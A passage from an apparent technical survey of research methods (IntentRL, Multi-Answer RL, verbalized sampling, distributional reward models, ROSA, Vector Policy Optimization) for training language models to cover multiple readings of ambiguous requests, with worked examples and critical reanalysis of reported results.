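On the conversational questions, Saparina and Lapata compare IntentRL with ACT, an earlier method that trains a model to ask clarifying questions. IntentRL scored 83.0 and ACT scored 75.1 on embedding similarity between their answers and the correct ones.

Embeddings reflect the topic of a text as well as its content, so a wrong answer about medieval Silesia can score fairly high. The measure also doesn't count the user's effort in replying to a question or reading several answers to find the right one. ACT's result comes from Zephyr 7B, which is older than Qwen3 4B, so the choice of model may explain some of the gap.

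Another of their experiments used the same trained model both to list readings and to ask clarifying questions. On Ambrosia's ambiguous questions, the IntentRL model covered every reading 74.1% of the time when it listed them, and 63.4% when it used its list to write an open-ended clarifying question and then answered each reply that a simulated user might give. The comparison somewhat favored listing, because the model had no training in asking questions and the simulated user sometimes left out a possible reply. However, a user who answered the clarifying question would see one result instead of up to five.

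The same experiment suggests that finding the readings is harder than presenting them. Untrained Qwen3 4B covered every reading in 8.4% of cases when it went straight to a clarifying question, and in 59.5% when it first received IntentRL's interpretations. A developer could therefore train a model to find the readings and decide separately whether it should list them or ask about them.

### Rewarding a set of answers and their confidences

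IntentRL's list doesn't indicate how likely each reading is. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to give several answers with a confidence for each. Their method, Multi-Answer RL, has the model write a fixed number *K* of different answers in one response. In the basic version, the reward is the number of correct answers, and a response that repeats an answer earns nothing. This is a set-level reward because it depends on the whole group of answers.

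A second version adds a confidence *q*ᵢ between 0 and 1 for each answer and subtracts the average squared error of these confidences, known as the **Brier score**:

reward = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ − (1/*K*) Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is correct and 0 if it isn't. If an answer is correct with probability *p* and the model reports *q*, the expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). This is smallest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best by reporting the true probability.

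In one of the paper's examples, a patient has a fever, chest pain and a cough that brings up blood. The model suggested a pulmonary embolism with a confidence of 0.45, pneumonia with 0.35 and tuberculosis with 0.20. The dataset lists nine plausible diagnoses for this patient, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not an embolism. Leaving aside a separate reward for format, the response earns

2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3 = 2 − 0.42 = 1.58

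The same diagnoses would have earned the full 2 with confidences of 0, 1 and 1. The model's confidences add up to 1, as though only one diagnosis could be correct.

For the film request, the meaning of the model's confidence in each sense would depend on how the developer marks the training answers. If the developer always marks both senses correct, the model should give each a confidence near 1, which doesn't reflect the 70/30 split between users. If the developer marks only the sense that the particular user meant as correct in each example, the model should learn to give sense A 0.7 and sense B 0.3, and could then put the more likely list first.

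### Three reasons to give several answers

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three tasks with *K* = 3 and compared its output with three separate samples from a version trained to give one answer. The table shows the basic method, without confidences.

| Task | Why several answers are useful | Correct answers per set, one-answer training | Multi-Answer RL | First answer correct, one-answer training | Multi-Answer RL |
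|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Several diagnoses fit the symptoms | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Trivia with passages removed | There is one right answer, but the evidence for it is missing | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Programming (MBPP) | Many programs can carry out one clear task | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The medical task is the most like an ambiguous request, because several answers are acceptable at once. The new training raised the score for the set of answers there. The first answer became less accurate, apparently because the model had to give three answers rather than because of the training. When the researchers only prompted the model trained on single answers to give three, its first answer was also correct 42% of the time, and its score for the set was lower, at 0.67.

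Puri and colleagues call that score coverage and define it as the share of the three answers that are correct. It doesn't measure how many of the valid answers the model found. In the example of the patient with a cough, two of the three suggestions are correct, but they cover only two of the nine listed diagnoses.

The medical figures are also hard to reconcile. If 79% of all answers are correct but only 42% of first answers are, the other two answers must be correct more than 97% of the time, even though the model is supposed to put its most likely answer first. The programming scores exceed 1, so they must be counts rather than shares, and the medical scores may be counts too. The improvement is about a quarter in both cases, and that figure is safer to rely on than 0.79.

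The questions in the trivia task are clear, so the model's multiple answers are guesses about a fact, and the user couldn't resolve the uncertainty by explaining what they meant. Fewer than 30% of the model's sets of answers contained the right one, but the version that gave confidences tended to make the confidences in each set add up to 1. Its confidence in its first answer was therefore less accurate than that of a model trained to give one answer with a confidence.

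The programming task uses MBPP's original descriptions, which Puri and colleagues treat as unambiguous. They count two programs as different if their code is structured differently, even if both do the same thing. In their example, the task is to check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the model's three programs convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in whether they store the text first. The third repeatedly divides by ten. It gives a different result for 0 and 5 because it treats zero as having no digits, which is a bug and not another reading of the task.

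None of these tasks tests whether a model can find the readings of an ambiguous instruction. To train a model to do this, a developer would need examples whose valid answers come from different readings, as in Ambrosia, and a rule that counts two answers as different only if they are based on different interpretations of what the user meant.

### Verbalized sampling

A developer can also ask for several answers without further training by using **verbalized sampling**, which means prompting the model for, say, five responses and a probability for each. Zhang and colleagues proposed the method in the work that measured typicality bias, annotators' preference for familiar text. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, and that the typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. They prove that such a list can match the distribution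 learned in pretraining, but not that it will.

Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied in meaning as ordinary prompting did. After DPO, poems from a Llama model trained with the open Tulu 3 recipe had a diversity score of 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with verbalized sampling, compared with 45.4% for the base model.

Asking for several responses may matter more than asking for probabilities. People rated how different pairs of responses were on a scale from 1 to 4:

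| | One response per request | A list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

A plain list gives nearly all of the improvement for jokes, but the probabilities seem to help for poems and stories. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that models gave the most varied answers when asked for all of them in a single prompt rather than one or two at a time.

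Either kind of list can reveal options that repeated sampling misses. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that 300 requests for a single travel destination produced only two different destinations, while one request for a distribution produced 35. Jang and colleagues found the same gap between describing and sampling with survey answers.

The stated probabilities deserve less trust than the list. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, its average probabilities were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text. But *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' stated confidence is often too high. Even a perfect match with web text wouldn't give the right probabilities for the film request, which depend on how many of this database's users mean each sense.

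Lists also work better for some questions than for others. Liu and colleagues scored sets of 50 answers by the quality of the distinct ones, where 100% means that all 50 are distinct and of the highest quality. The best of 18 open-weight models reached 96.9% on simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, but 23.8% on open-ended requests from real chats. GPT-5.4's 16% on Ambrosia suggests that listing the readings of a database question is hard too, even when the prompt asks for them.

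### What a longer response costs

Giving three answers in one response takes fewer tokens than generating three separate responses. In Puri and colleagues' medical task, the combined response averaged 677 tokens, compared with 1,191 for three separate samples. The combined response is still about 1.7 times as long as one ordinary response, and a model with *K* fixed at three writes three answers even when the user needs one. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for several responses at once could lower their quality, more so in smaller models.

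The order of the answers affects how much users have to read. If sense A comes first under a clear label, only the 30% of users who want the other sense need to look at the second list. If the order is random, half of users have to read past a list they don't want. IntentRL's reward doesn't depend on order, so a developer would need confidences like those of Puri and colleagues, or the product's records, to decide which reading to put first.

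Some requests have too many readings to list. About 7% of the questions in AmbigQA have more than five, and one has 41. For very vague requests, Saparina and Lapata recommend asking a clarifying question instead. They suspect the best general format is a short multiple-choice list with room for the user to write something else. They compared the formats only with automatic scores and did not test which one people prefer.

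### Actions that a model can take only once

A model can show two lists of films, but it can't send a single payment to two different people or book a single trip for two different dates. When a request calls for an action, the model can still work out what each reading would involve, then ask a clarifying question that explains the consequences of each choice before it does anything. A coding agent can go further and build each version in a separate copy of the project, though this takes more computing and leaves more code for someone to review.

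Sometimes the model can safely do part of the job. In the earlier example, the user wants to keep horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget and delete everything else. Under both readings, the comedies should go, and so should thrillers with any other budget. The readings differ only on horror films with other budgets. The model can delete the films that both readings exclude, keep the disputed ones and ask about those. A flight booking can't be divided like this, so if the date is unclear, the model has to ask before it pays.

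## Rewards as distributions

A single score for each response hides disagreement between readers, so some researchers replace it with a probability distribution. The distribution can be over the score of one response. For example, an answer to the film request that silently assumes sense A scores 1 for 70% of users and 0 for the other 30%. The distribution can also be over reward functions, each of which scores every possible response from one reader's point of view. For the film request, a function that rewards only sense A would have probability 0.7, and one that rewards only sense B would have probability 0.3.

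The distribution over reward functions contains more information than separate score distributions for each response. Suppose 70% of users would accept response A and 30% would accept response B. If these are different people, showing both responses satisfies everyone. If everyone who would accept B would also accept A, showing both satisfies only 70%, no more than A alone. The score distributions of A and B are the same in both cases.

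### Learning a spread from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that ordinary preference learning follows the Borda count, also proposed **distributional preference learning**, in which the reward model outputs a score distribution for each response. In the mean-and-variance form, the distribution is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the categorical form, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. Both forms train on ordinary comparisons. For the mean-and-variance form, the predicted vote is

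P(*a* preferred to *b*) = Φ((μ(*a*) − μ(*b*)) / √(σ(*a*)² + σ(*b*)²))

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *t*. The categorical form adds up the probabilities of all pairs of scores in which *a* has the higher one, and counts ties as half.

The training data doesn't record how much annotators disagree about a response, so the model infers it from votes that don't fit a single score for each response. Suppose a response wins about half of its comparisons whether the rival is good, mediocre or poor. A response that ties with a mediocre rival should easily beat a poor one, so a single score can't explain these results, but a wide distribution of scores can. If the three rivals have means of 1, 0 and −1 and a σ of 1, a response with mean 0 and σ = 10 should win 46%, 50% and 54% of the time. With σ = 1, it should win 24%, 50% and 76%.

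Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. With the original labels, reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. This made the experiment cleaner, but it means the researchers partly constructed the hidden disagreement.

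They summarise the disagreement in a dataset with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average σ²)

which is the share of the variation in scores that the text of the prompt and response explains. In the mean-and-variance form, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical form gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both forms detected the mixture without any information about the criteria. The absolute values mean little, since a dataset with a single criterion scored 0.53 in one form and a mixture scored 0.53 in the other.

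### Choosing by the low end of the distribution

A harmful answer that follows instructions well scores high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, so its scores should have a wide spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore ranked responses by the 1% quantile, the score that a response should exceed 99% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is μ − 2.33σ. If a harmful answer has a mean of 1.0 and a σ of 1.0, and a refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a σ of 0.2, the harmful answer has the higher mean, but the refusal ranks first because its 1% quantile is 0.03 and the harmful answer's is −1.33.

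The test with prompts designed to trick a chatbot used 187 pairs of answers, each with one harmful and one safe. Another test measured how often each model agreed with annotators about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model trained on both criteria | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
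| Mean and variance, ranked by the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, ranked by the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself, since both new models did worse than the ordinary one when their means were used for ranking. The benefit came from using the low quantile instead, which nearly halved the rate for the categorical model compared with the ordinary one.

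For the film request, scoring responses by a low quantile of their reward favours the one that runs both queries and labels the two lists. If that response is worth 0.9 to everyone, its 1% quantile is 0.9, while a silent answer in either sense has a 1% quantile of 0. Ordinary comparisons ranked the labelled pair below a silent answer in sense A, so scoring by a low quantile is an improvement, provided the model has learned the distributions correctly.

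But under a 1% quantile, a reply that fails any group of more than 1% of users scores low, however well it serves everyone else. An answer that silently assumes sense A gets the same score as one that silently assumes sense B, although the first suits more than twice as many people. A vague reply worth 0.3 to everybody would also score higher than a list that is exactly right for 70%.

A gentler rule lets the developer choose how much caution to apply. DARC, a method that Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) present in *DARC*, picks among finished candidate responses without retraining the model. It ranks them by

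−(1/κ) × log(average over readers of exp(−κ × score))

where κ sets the degree of caution. With κ close to 0 this is the ordinary average, and as κ grows it approaches the worst score. The silent answer in sense A is worth 0.70 on average, 0.58 at κ = 1 and 0.24 at κ = 5. The vague reply stays at 0.3 throughout, so it wins only at the more cautious setting.

Zou and colleagues derive guarantees for the case in which several people have rated every candidate response. Deployed systems rarely have such ratings, so DARC instead uses how much a reward model's scores vary when the input changes slightly. The researchers checked this substitute against human disagreement, but they don't claim that the guarantees hold for it. DARC also chooses only among the policy's candidates, so it can't pick a response that covers both senses if the policy never writes one.

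### Later distributional reward models

The mean-and-variance form has a gap that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* sets out to close. Multiplying every mean and every σ by the same number leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. A 70/30 vote fits a gap of 0.74 between means when both spreads are 1, and equally a gap of 7.4 when both are 10. (The ratio r² is unaffected, because the factor cancels.)

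The proposed solution adds two labels per response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the response's quality exceeds them with probabilities of 80% and 30%. If quality is normally distributed, its mean lies 0.84σ above the low threshold and 0.52σ below the high one. The thresholds are therefore 1.37σ apart, so σ is about 0.73 and the mean is about 0.62.

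After training on MultiPref, the method reached between 78.4% and 82.1% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 73.2% for a plain mean-and-variance model. The plain model did about as well as one with a single score. However, the method also had threshold labels from another reward model or a language model judge, which gave it information its competitors lacked. Each response got one verdict from one scorer, so the spread the method learned may not match how much readers disagree.

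A normal curve also has only one peak. Readers score a silent answer in sense A either 1 or 0, with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so the matching curve peaks at 0.7, a score that no reader gives. Its 1% quantile is −0.37, below any actual score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) keeps a categorical distribution over a fixed set of ratings, which can have two peaks.

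Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, do not choose the distribution's shape in advance. Their model starts from a random number and removes the noise in steps, guided by the prompt and response, to produce a score. It repeats this 32 times to get a sample of scores. They compared these samples with repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2, where 28% of responses had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters. The average distance from the human distributions, on a five-point scale, was 0.80 for the model's distributions and 1.03 for a single distribution used for every response.

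The number of peaks is a weaker guide to disagreement. The model predicted several peaks for 55.5% of responses whose ratings differed by at least two points, and for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most one. Because the second group is larger, annotators roughly agreed on nearly half of the responses with several predicted peaks.

Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each candidate's mean reward before picking the best one improved results by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points, which is too little to justify the extra work. Letting the model abstain on the 30% of cases where it was least certain raised accuracy on the rest by 4.6 to 7.3 points on one benchmark and by an average of 2.8 on another. A system could ask the user about such cases, but Wang and colleagues did not test that. Their benchmarks also don't separate ambiguous prompts from difficult ones.

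When they used the model to train a policy, they rewarded the average of its scores. This brings back the original problem, because any fixed summary, such as an average or a quantile, is a single score to maximise. The spread of scores shows that readers disagree about a response, but not what each reader wanted, so the policy can't learn from it that sense B would satisfy the people whom sense A disappoints.

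### Rewarding a set of answers under several reward functions

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the policy on a distribution over reward functions instead. The method, **ROSA** (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), samples *n* responses to a prompt. It finds the highest score any response gets under each reward function, then averages these scores, weighting each by the probability of its reward function.

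Suppose the policy answers the film request in sense A with probability *p* and otherwise in sense B. With several reward functions but only one response, averaging turns the functions back into one reward, and the objective, 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), is highest at *p* = 1. With several responses but only one function, the policy also has no incentive to keep both senses. Always using sense A is best if the function rewards only sense A, and it earns the maximum even if the function accepts both.

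With both ingredients and *n* = 2, a user who means sense A goes without only if both responses use sense B, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)². A user who means sense B goes without with probability *p*². The objective is therefore

0.7(1 − (1 − *p*)²) + 0.3(1 − *p*²)

Its slope is 1.4(1 − *p*) − 0.6*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.7. The best policy reproduces the split between users and earns 0.79, against 0.70 for always using sense A. A larger set moves the best policy towards an even split:

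| Responses in the set | Best share for sense A | Users whose sense appears in the set | Users whose sense a single response matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 79% | 58% |
| 3 | 60% | 89% | 54% |
| 8 | 53% | 99.6% | 51% |

The number of samples determines how strongly training favours minority readings when some readings are more common than others. If all readings are equally common, any set of two or more samples leads to an equal split between the readings.

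At *n* = 2, the policy matches the users only when there are two readings. GX-Chen and colleagues give a general formula for reward functions that each accept a different single answer. If three readings have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the best policy for *n* = 2 uses the first two in a ratio of 2 to 1 and never the third. With *n* = 4, it uses the third 11% of the time. A developer who picks a small *n* to save computing may therefore lose rare readings altogether.

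During training, each response gets credit for how much the best score would fall without it. In a group of three answers in sense A and one in sense B, removing any one A answer changes nothing, so each gets zero. The B answer gets 0.3 because no other answer satisfies the function for sense B. GRPO, with a test that accepts only sense A, would have made that answer less likely. But ROSA can't credit an answer that never appears, so it protects sense B only while the policy still sometimes samples it. A variant called ROSA+Softmax replaces the best score with an average weighted towards high scores, so that duplicates still get some credit.

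ROSA can also favour a response that covers both senses. If both functions give the labelled pair 0.9, always producing it gives an objective of 0.9, compared with 0.79 for alternating between silent answers. The optimal policy for *n* = 2 produces the labelled pair 75% of the time, a silent answer in sense A 21% and one in sense B 5%, for an objective of 0.916. Occasional silent answers raise the objective because the other response in the set may make up for a wrong guess. A user who sees only one response gets an average value of 0.83 from this policy, less than the 0.9 from always getting the labelled pair.

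### Experiments with ROSA

The simplest experiment used a tiny model that writes integers and two exactly opposed reward functions. One rewarded the model for matching whether the last number in the prompt was odd or even, and the other rewarded it for not matching. Ordinary training averages the two rewards to zero, so the model learned nothing. With ROSA, the model learned to produce both kinds of answer, each about half the time.

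GX-Chen and colleagues then trained the small model Gemma 2 2B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight samples per problem. They used four equally weighted reward functions, each of which rewarded correct answers only in one length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, or longer. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced correct answers in all four ranges and was at least as likely as ordinary training to produce a correct answer in a given number of attempts.

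In the published examples, the model was asked to evaluate (1 + 2i)6 − 3i and wrote one answer of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The long one repeats the same two-line calculation several times between remarks about the uses of complex numbers. It meets a reward for length, but few people who wanted a fuller explanation would find it useful.

In a third experiment, eight judges assessed each mathematics answer, but only six, three or one of them had the correct solution, and the model was not told which. ROSA performed better with the faulty judges than ordinary training did. It also outperformed two cautious methods, which set the reward to the lowest of the eight verdicts or to their average minus their standard deviation. The model trained with ROSA was also more likely to solve problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, in at least one of several attempts.

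This result is better than the theory predicts. If six judges accept the correct answer and the other two each accept a different wrong one, the best policy for sets of eight gives the correct answer only 44% of the time. The model could probably learn to solve problems but not to predict which wrong answer a faulty judge would accept. A plausible but unwanted reading of an instruction is much easier to learn, so ROSA could give it more weight than this experiment suggests.

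The experiments show that ROSA can keep several kinds of answer in use when someone has already written a reward function for each kind. None of the experiments used ambiguous instructions.

### Where the reward functions would come from

For a real prompt, a developer needs both the readings and the share of users who mean each one. For a database question with several known valid queries, each query can serve as its own reward function, but the shares have to come from product records or an estimate. If 95% of users mean one reading and the developer mistakenly gives both readings equal weight, half of all single responses will use a reading that only 5% of users want.

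Annotators' votes are another possible source. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn a small set of weighted reward functions from these votes without knowing who cast each one. For any two responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it. For the film request, two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 match the split exactly, while any single ranking would imply a unanimous vote.

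They prove that a small group of reward functions can match annotators' votes well, and that the number needed grows in inverse proportion to the average squared error allowed. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, so they add one reward model at a time, training each on the error left by the earlier ones. The resulting groups matched annotators' votes better than the best possible single ranking.

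Matching the votes doesn't reveal how individual annotators rank the responses, though. Suppose half the annotators rank a silent answer in sense A first, the labelled pair second and a silent answer in sense B last, while the other half rank them in the reverse order. Every pair of responses then splits the votes 50/50. The votes would be the same if half ranked them A, B, labelled pair and the other half ranked them labelled pair, B, A. The labelled pair is everyone's second choice in the first population, but the last choice of half the annotators in the second. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any group of functions that fits the votes. The difference matters for ROSA, which would train different policies for the two populations.

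A developer can also start from fixed criteria, such as brevity and detail, and draw random weights for them. Each set of weights defines a reward function.

### What one user gains

When a user asks once and receives one response, randomising between readings does no better, on average, than always choosing the more common one. If 70 of 100 users mean reading A and 30 mean reading B, a policy that chooses A 70% of the time satisfies 49 of the first group and 9 of the second. Compared with always choosing A, nine users gain and 21 lose.

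A model can usually give both lists or ask which one the user wants, so it has little reason to choose between them at random. Random choice could be defended as fair, since otherwise the minority never gets its reading, but lotteries are a fair way to allocate things that people can't share, such as a single place on a course. Randomising also doesn't tell the user that the model made a choice, and a user who asks again may get a different list without knowing why.

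The variety becomes useful when a system can combine answers or choose between them before responding to the user. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways of using several policies: showing their answers together or merging them, picking the policy that fits a preference the user has stated, and sampling one at random. Only the last leaves the user's answer to chance. GX-Chen and colleagues also list later adaptation to individual users as a reason to keep a policy varied. A system could draw eight answers to the film request from a policy trained with ROSA, run the queries, group those that return the same films and show one labelled list per group. By the calculation above, 99.6% of users would find their reading among the lists, but the system would have to generate eight answers and users would have a second list to scroll past.

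## Vector-valued rewards

A vector-valued reward keeps a separate score for each criterion, test or type of user instead of adding them up. For the film request, the vector could hold a response's value to someone who means sense A and its value to someone who means sense B. A silent answer in sense A scores (1, 0), a silent answer in sense B scores (0, 1), and a vague reply that half helps everyone scores (0.5, 0.5). With equal weights, all three have a weighted sum of 0.5. The sum doesn't show that the two silent answers together would serve everyone, while a second copy of the vague reply would add nothing.

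Developers often already have vector-valued rewards but reduce them to a single number. For example, if a programming task has four tests and the reward is the share of tests passed, a program that passes only the first two and a program that passes only the last two both get 0.5.

### Pareto-optimal and supported responses

A response is **Pareto-optimal** if no other available response is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. The Pareto-optimal responses form the Pareto front. If the available responses score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), all three are on the front. A response scoring (0.5, 0.5) wouldn't be, because (0.6, 0.6) beats it on both components.

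A response is **supported** if some choice of weights makes it the single best response. Let *w* be the weight on sense A and 1 − *w* the weight on sense B. The response (1, 0) scores *w*, (0, 1) scores 1 − *w*, and the compromise (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.6 at any weighting. All three are supported, because (1, 0) scores highest when *w* is above 0.6, (0, 1) when *w* is below 0.4, and the compromise when *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6.

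Every supported response is Pareto-optimal, but some Pareto-optimal responses are not supported. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compromise that scores (0.49, 0.49). No other response beats it on both components, but at any weighting one of the specialised answers scores at least 0.5, so a method that scores single responses only by weighted sums will never prefer the compromise. A developer who cared most about the worse-served user would still rank it first, because each specialised answer gives one user 0.

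### How Vector Policy Optimization scores a set

**Vector Policy Optimization** (VPO) trains a policy to give several answers that are good in different ways. The policy writes *m* answers in one generation, as in Multi-Answer RL, so it can make each answer different from the ones before it. A scorer gives each answer a vector. The training program then draws random weightings, finds the best answer in the set under each, and averages those best scores:

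R(S) = average over weightings *w* of (highest *w* · r(*y*) among the answers *y* in S)

where *w* · r(*y*) is the weighted sum of the answer's scores. In the experiments, *m* was 3 and the program drew 100 weightings per prompt, with every possible weighting equally likely. GRPO compared eight such sets per prompt under the same weightings, and every token in a set got the same credit. A poor answer therefore gains from being in a good set, whereas ROSA credits each response separately.

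With the three responses above and *w* uniform between 0 and 1, the possible sets earn:

| Answers in the set | Reward |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) | 0.68 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.76 |

With the two specialised answers, the best score is the larger of *w* and 1 − *w*, which averages 0.75. With one specialised answer and the compromise, the best score stays at 0.6 until *w* reaches 0.6 and then rises steadily to 1, so it averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The best pair therefore excludes the compromise, even though it is the best single answer.

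Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove the general version. If *m* is at least the number of supported responses, the best set contains all of them. If *m* is smaller, the best set consists of *m* different responses. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find the best set.

A compromise belongs in the best pair if it is good enough, which in this example means scoring above about 0.71 on both components. The response that runs both film queries and labels the lists scores (0.9, 0.9). Its reward is 0.9 alone and 0.905 when paired with a silent answer, so VPO would favour it too.

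Uniform weightings suit criteria that people can value in any proportion, such as brevity and detail. But everyone who sends the film request means one sense or the other, so the realistic weightings are (1, 0) for 70% of users and (0, 1) for 30%. Under these weightings, the two specialised answers together score 1.0, and the best single answer is the silent one in sense A, which scores 0.7 against the compromise's 0.6. The proof covers distributions that put nearly all their probability close to these extremes, but Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested only the uniform distribution.

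### Results with 30 samples

The main measure was best@30, the highest score among 30 sampled answers. The researchers scored each answer with the same fixed weighting that ordinary GRPO had trained on. MuSiQue questions require combining information from two to four of twenty paragraphs, and the reward vector has four components for citing the right paragraphs and one for the answer. In EUREQA, the model identifies five hidden people or things from a chain of clues. ToolRL tests whether the model calls software tools with the right names and arguments. In the maze task, the model plans a route that collects gold and diamonds and avoids lava.

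| Task | Untrained model | GRPO | Max@k training | Multi-Answer RL | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.633 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.905 | 0.952 |
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.436 | 0.593 |

Max@k training is the most informative comparison for VPO because it also rewards the best of several answers but uses a single fixed score. It closes about 70% of the gap between GRPO and VPO on MuSiQue, and it matches VPO on ToolRL. Keeping the reward components separate improves results on the other tasks, but by less than VPO's full lead over GRPO.

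Random weights don't help by themselves. When the policy gave one answer at a time, drawing a random weighting for each training example left best@30 on MuSiQue at 0.728, the same as GRPO. Giving GRPO more compute didn't close the gap with VPO either. With three times as many attempts per prompt, GRPO reached 0.763 on the best of three answers, while VPO reached 0.779 with the original number of attempts.

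VPO's answers on MuSiQue also differed much more than GRPO's in what they got right. The average distance between the reward vectors of two answers (the sum of the differences on each component) was 0.587 after VPO and 0.054 after GRPO. VPO kept most of the untrained model's variety, and more of the distinct vectors scored well. Among 30 answers, the untrained model produced about four distinct vectors, of which an average of 0.88 reached half the maximum score. After GRPO there were 1.33, of which 1.09 reached it, and after VPO there were 3.33, of which 2.44 did.

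The distance between answers is a poor measure of their usefulness, since a failed answer is also far from a good one. On ToolRL, the average distance was ten times as large after VPO training as after Max@k training, but the best answer was no better.

### Where VPO did worse

VPO's single answers tend to be weaker than GRPO's. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO solved more programming problems on the first attempt, and VPO overtook it only with more attempts. In a separate pair of runs on MuSiQue, the average single answer scored 0.735 after GRPO and 0.663 after VPO. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues say the method is meant for systems that search through many candidates. On 32 of the hardest programming problems, the best of 30 programs passed an average of 44% of the tests after VPO and 26% after GRPO. VPO is less suited to someone who asks for a list of films and reads only one answer.

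The maze result is less favorable to VPO. With 30 samples, the untrained model scored 0.714, well above every trained model. VPO beat the untrained model with three samples (0.512 against 0.341), but the two were level by ten. So VPO made good routes more common but lost some of the best routes that the original model could find. This is easy to miss because the researchers exclude untrained models when marking the best result in each column. They also trained each method only once per task.

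VPO is of little use when the criteria nearly coincide. On UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary chat prompts, a reward model scored responses for overall quality, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The average correlation between these scores was 0.95 in VPO's answers. VPO's best of 50 answers scored 0.776, against 0.779 for GRPO, and its average single answer scored 0.700, the same as the untrained model's. Using readings of the instruction as the criteria would avoid this problem, because two readings by definition call for different answers. But criteria like these five would not separate the readings, since "instruction following" presupposes a reading of the instruction.

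None of these tasks has an ambiguous instruction. MuSiQue and EUREQA have one right answer per question. The maze is the closest, because gold lies near one corner and diamonds near another, and the step limit doesn't allow reaching both. But the prompt asks for both gold and diamonds, so the model has to trade off two stated goals rather than guess what the user meant. One could infer from the theory that VPO would preserve different readings of a request, but none of these experiments tested that.

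### Policies that take the weights as an input

Another approach is to tell the model which weighting to use. *One Model for All* (2026) argues for this, on the grounds that the usual pipeline commits to a "developer-chosen average preference", whereas a controllable model changes its behaviour when the user states different priorities.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this on the maze task by adding the weights to the prompt and rewarding the matching weighted sum. The policy collapsed, scoring 0.205 with both three and six samples, whether the prompt contained the target weights or random ones. I wouldn't conclude much about the approach in general from this run, because it scored below the untrained model's 0.341 and so failed at mazes as well as at following weights. Each maze also kept one weighting throughout training, so the model never saw that different weights can require different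 routes through the same maze.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, got the approach to work with LLaMA-2-7B. Their prompts begin with phrases like "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the trained model listed some at 100% helpful, added a reminder about local laws and licences at 50/50, and refused at 100% harmless.

The choice of training weights mattered a lot. Weights concentrated around 50/50 were good enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but left the model with hardly any range for humour and helpfulness. Weights closer to the extremes restored that range. Lee and colleagues therefore let the distribution of weights shift during training towards the weights under which the model currently scores worst. Their method took about 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model at each of eleven weightings.

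Fine control over trade-offs probably requires training. *MATO* (2026) reports that stating weights in an untrained model's prompt gave good responses but an uneven spread of trade-offs.

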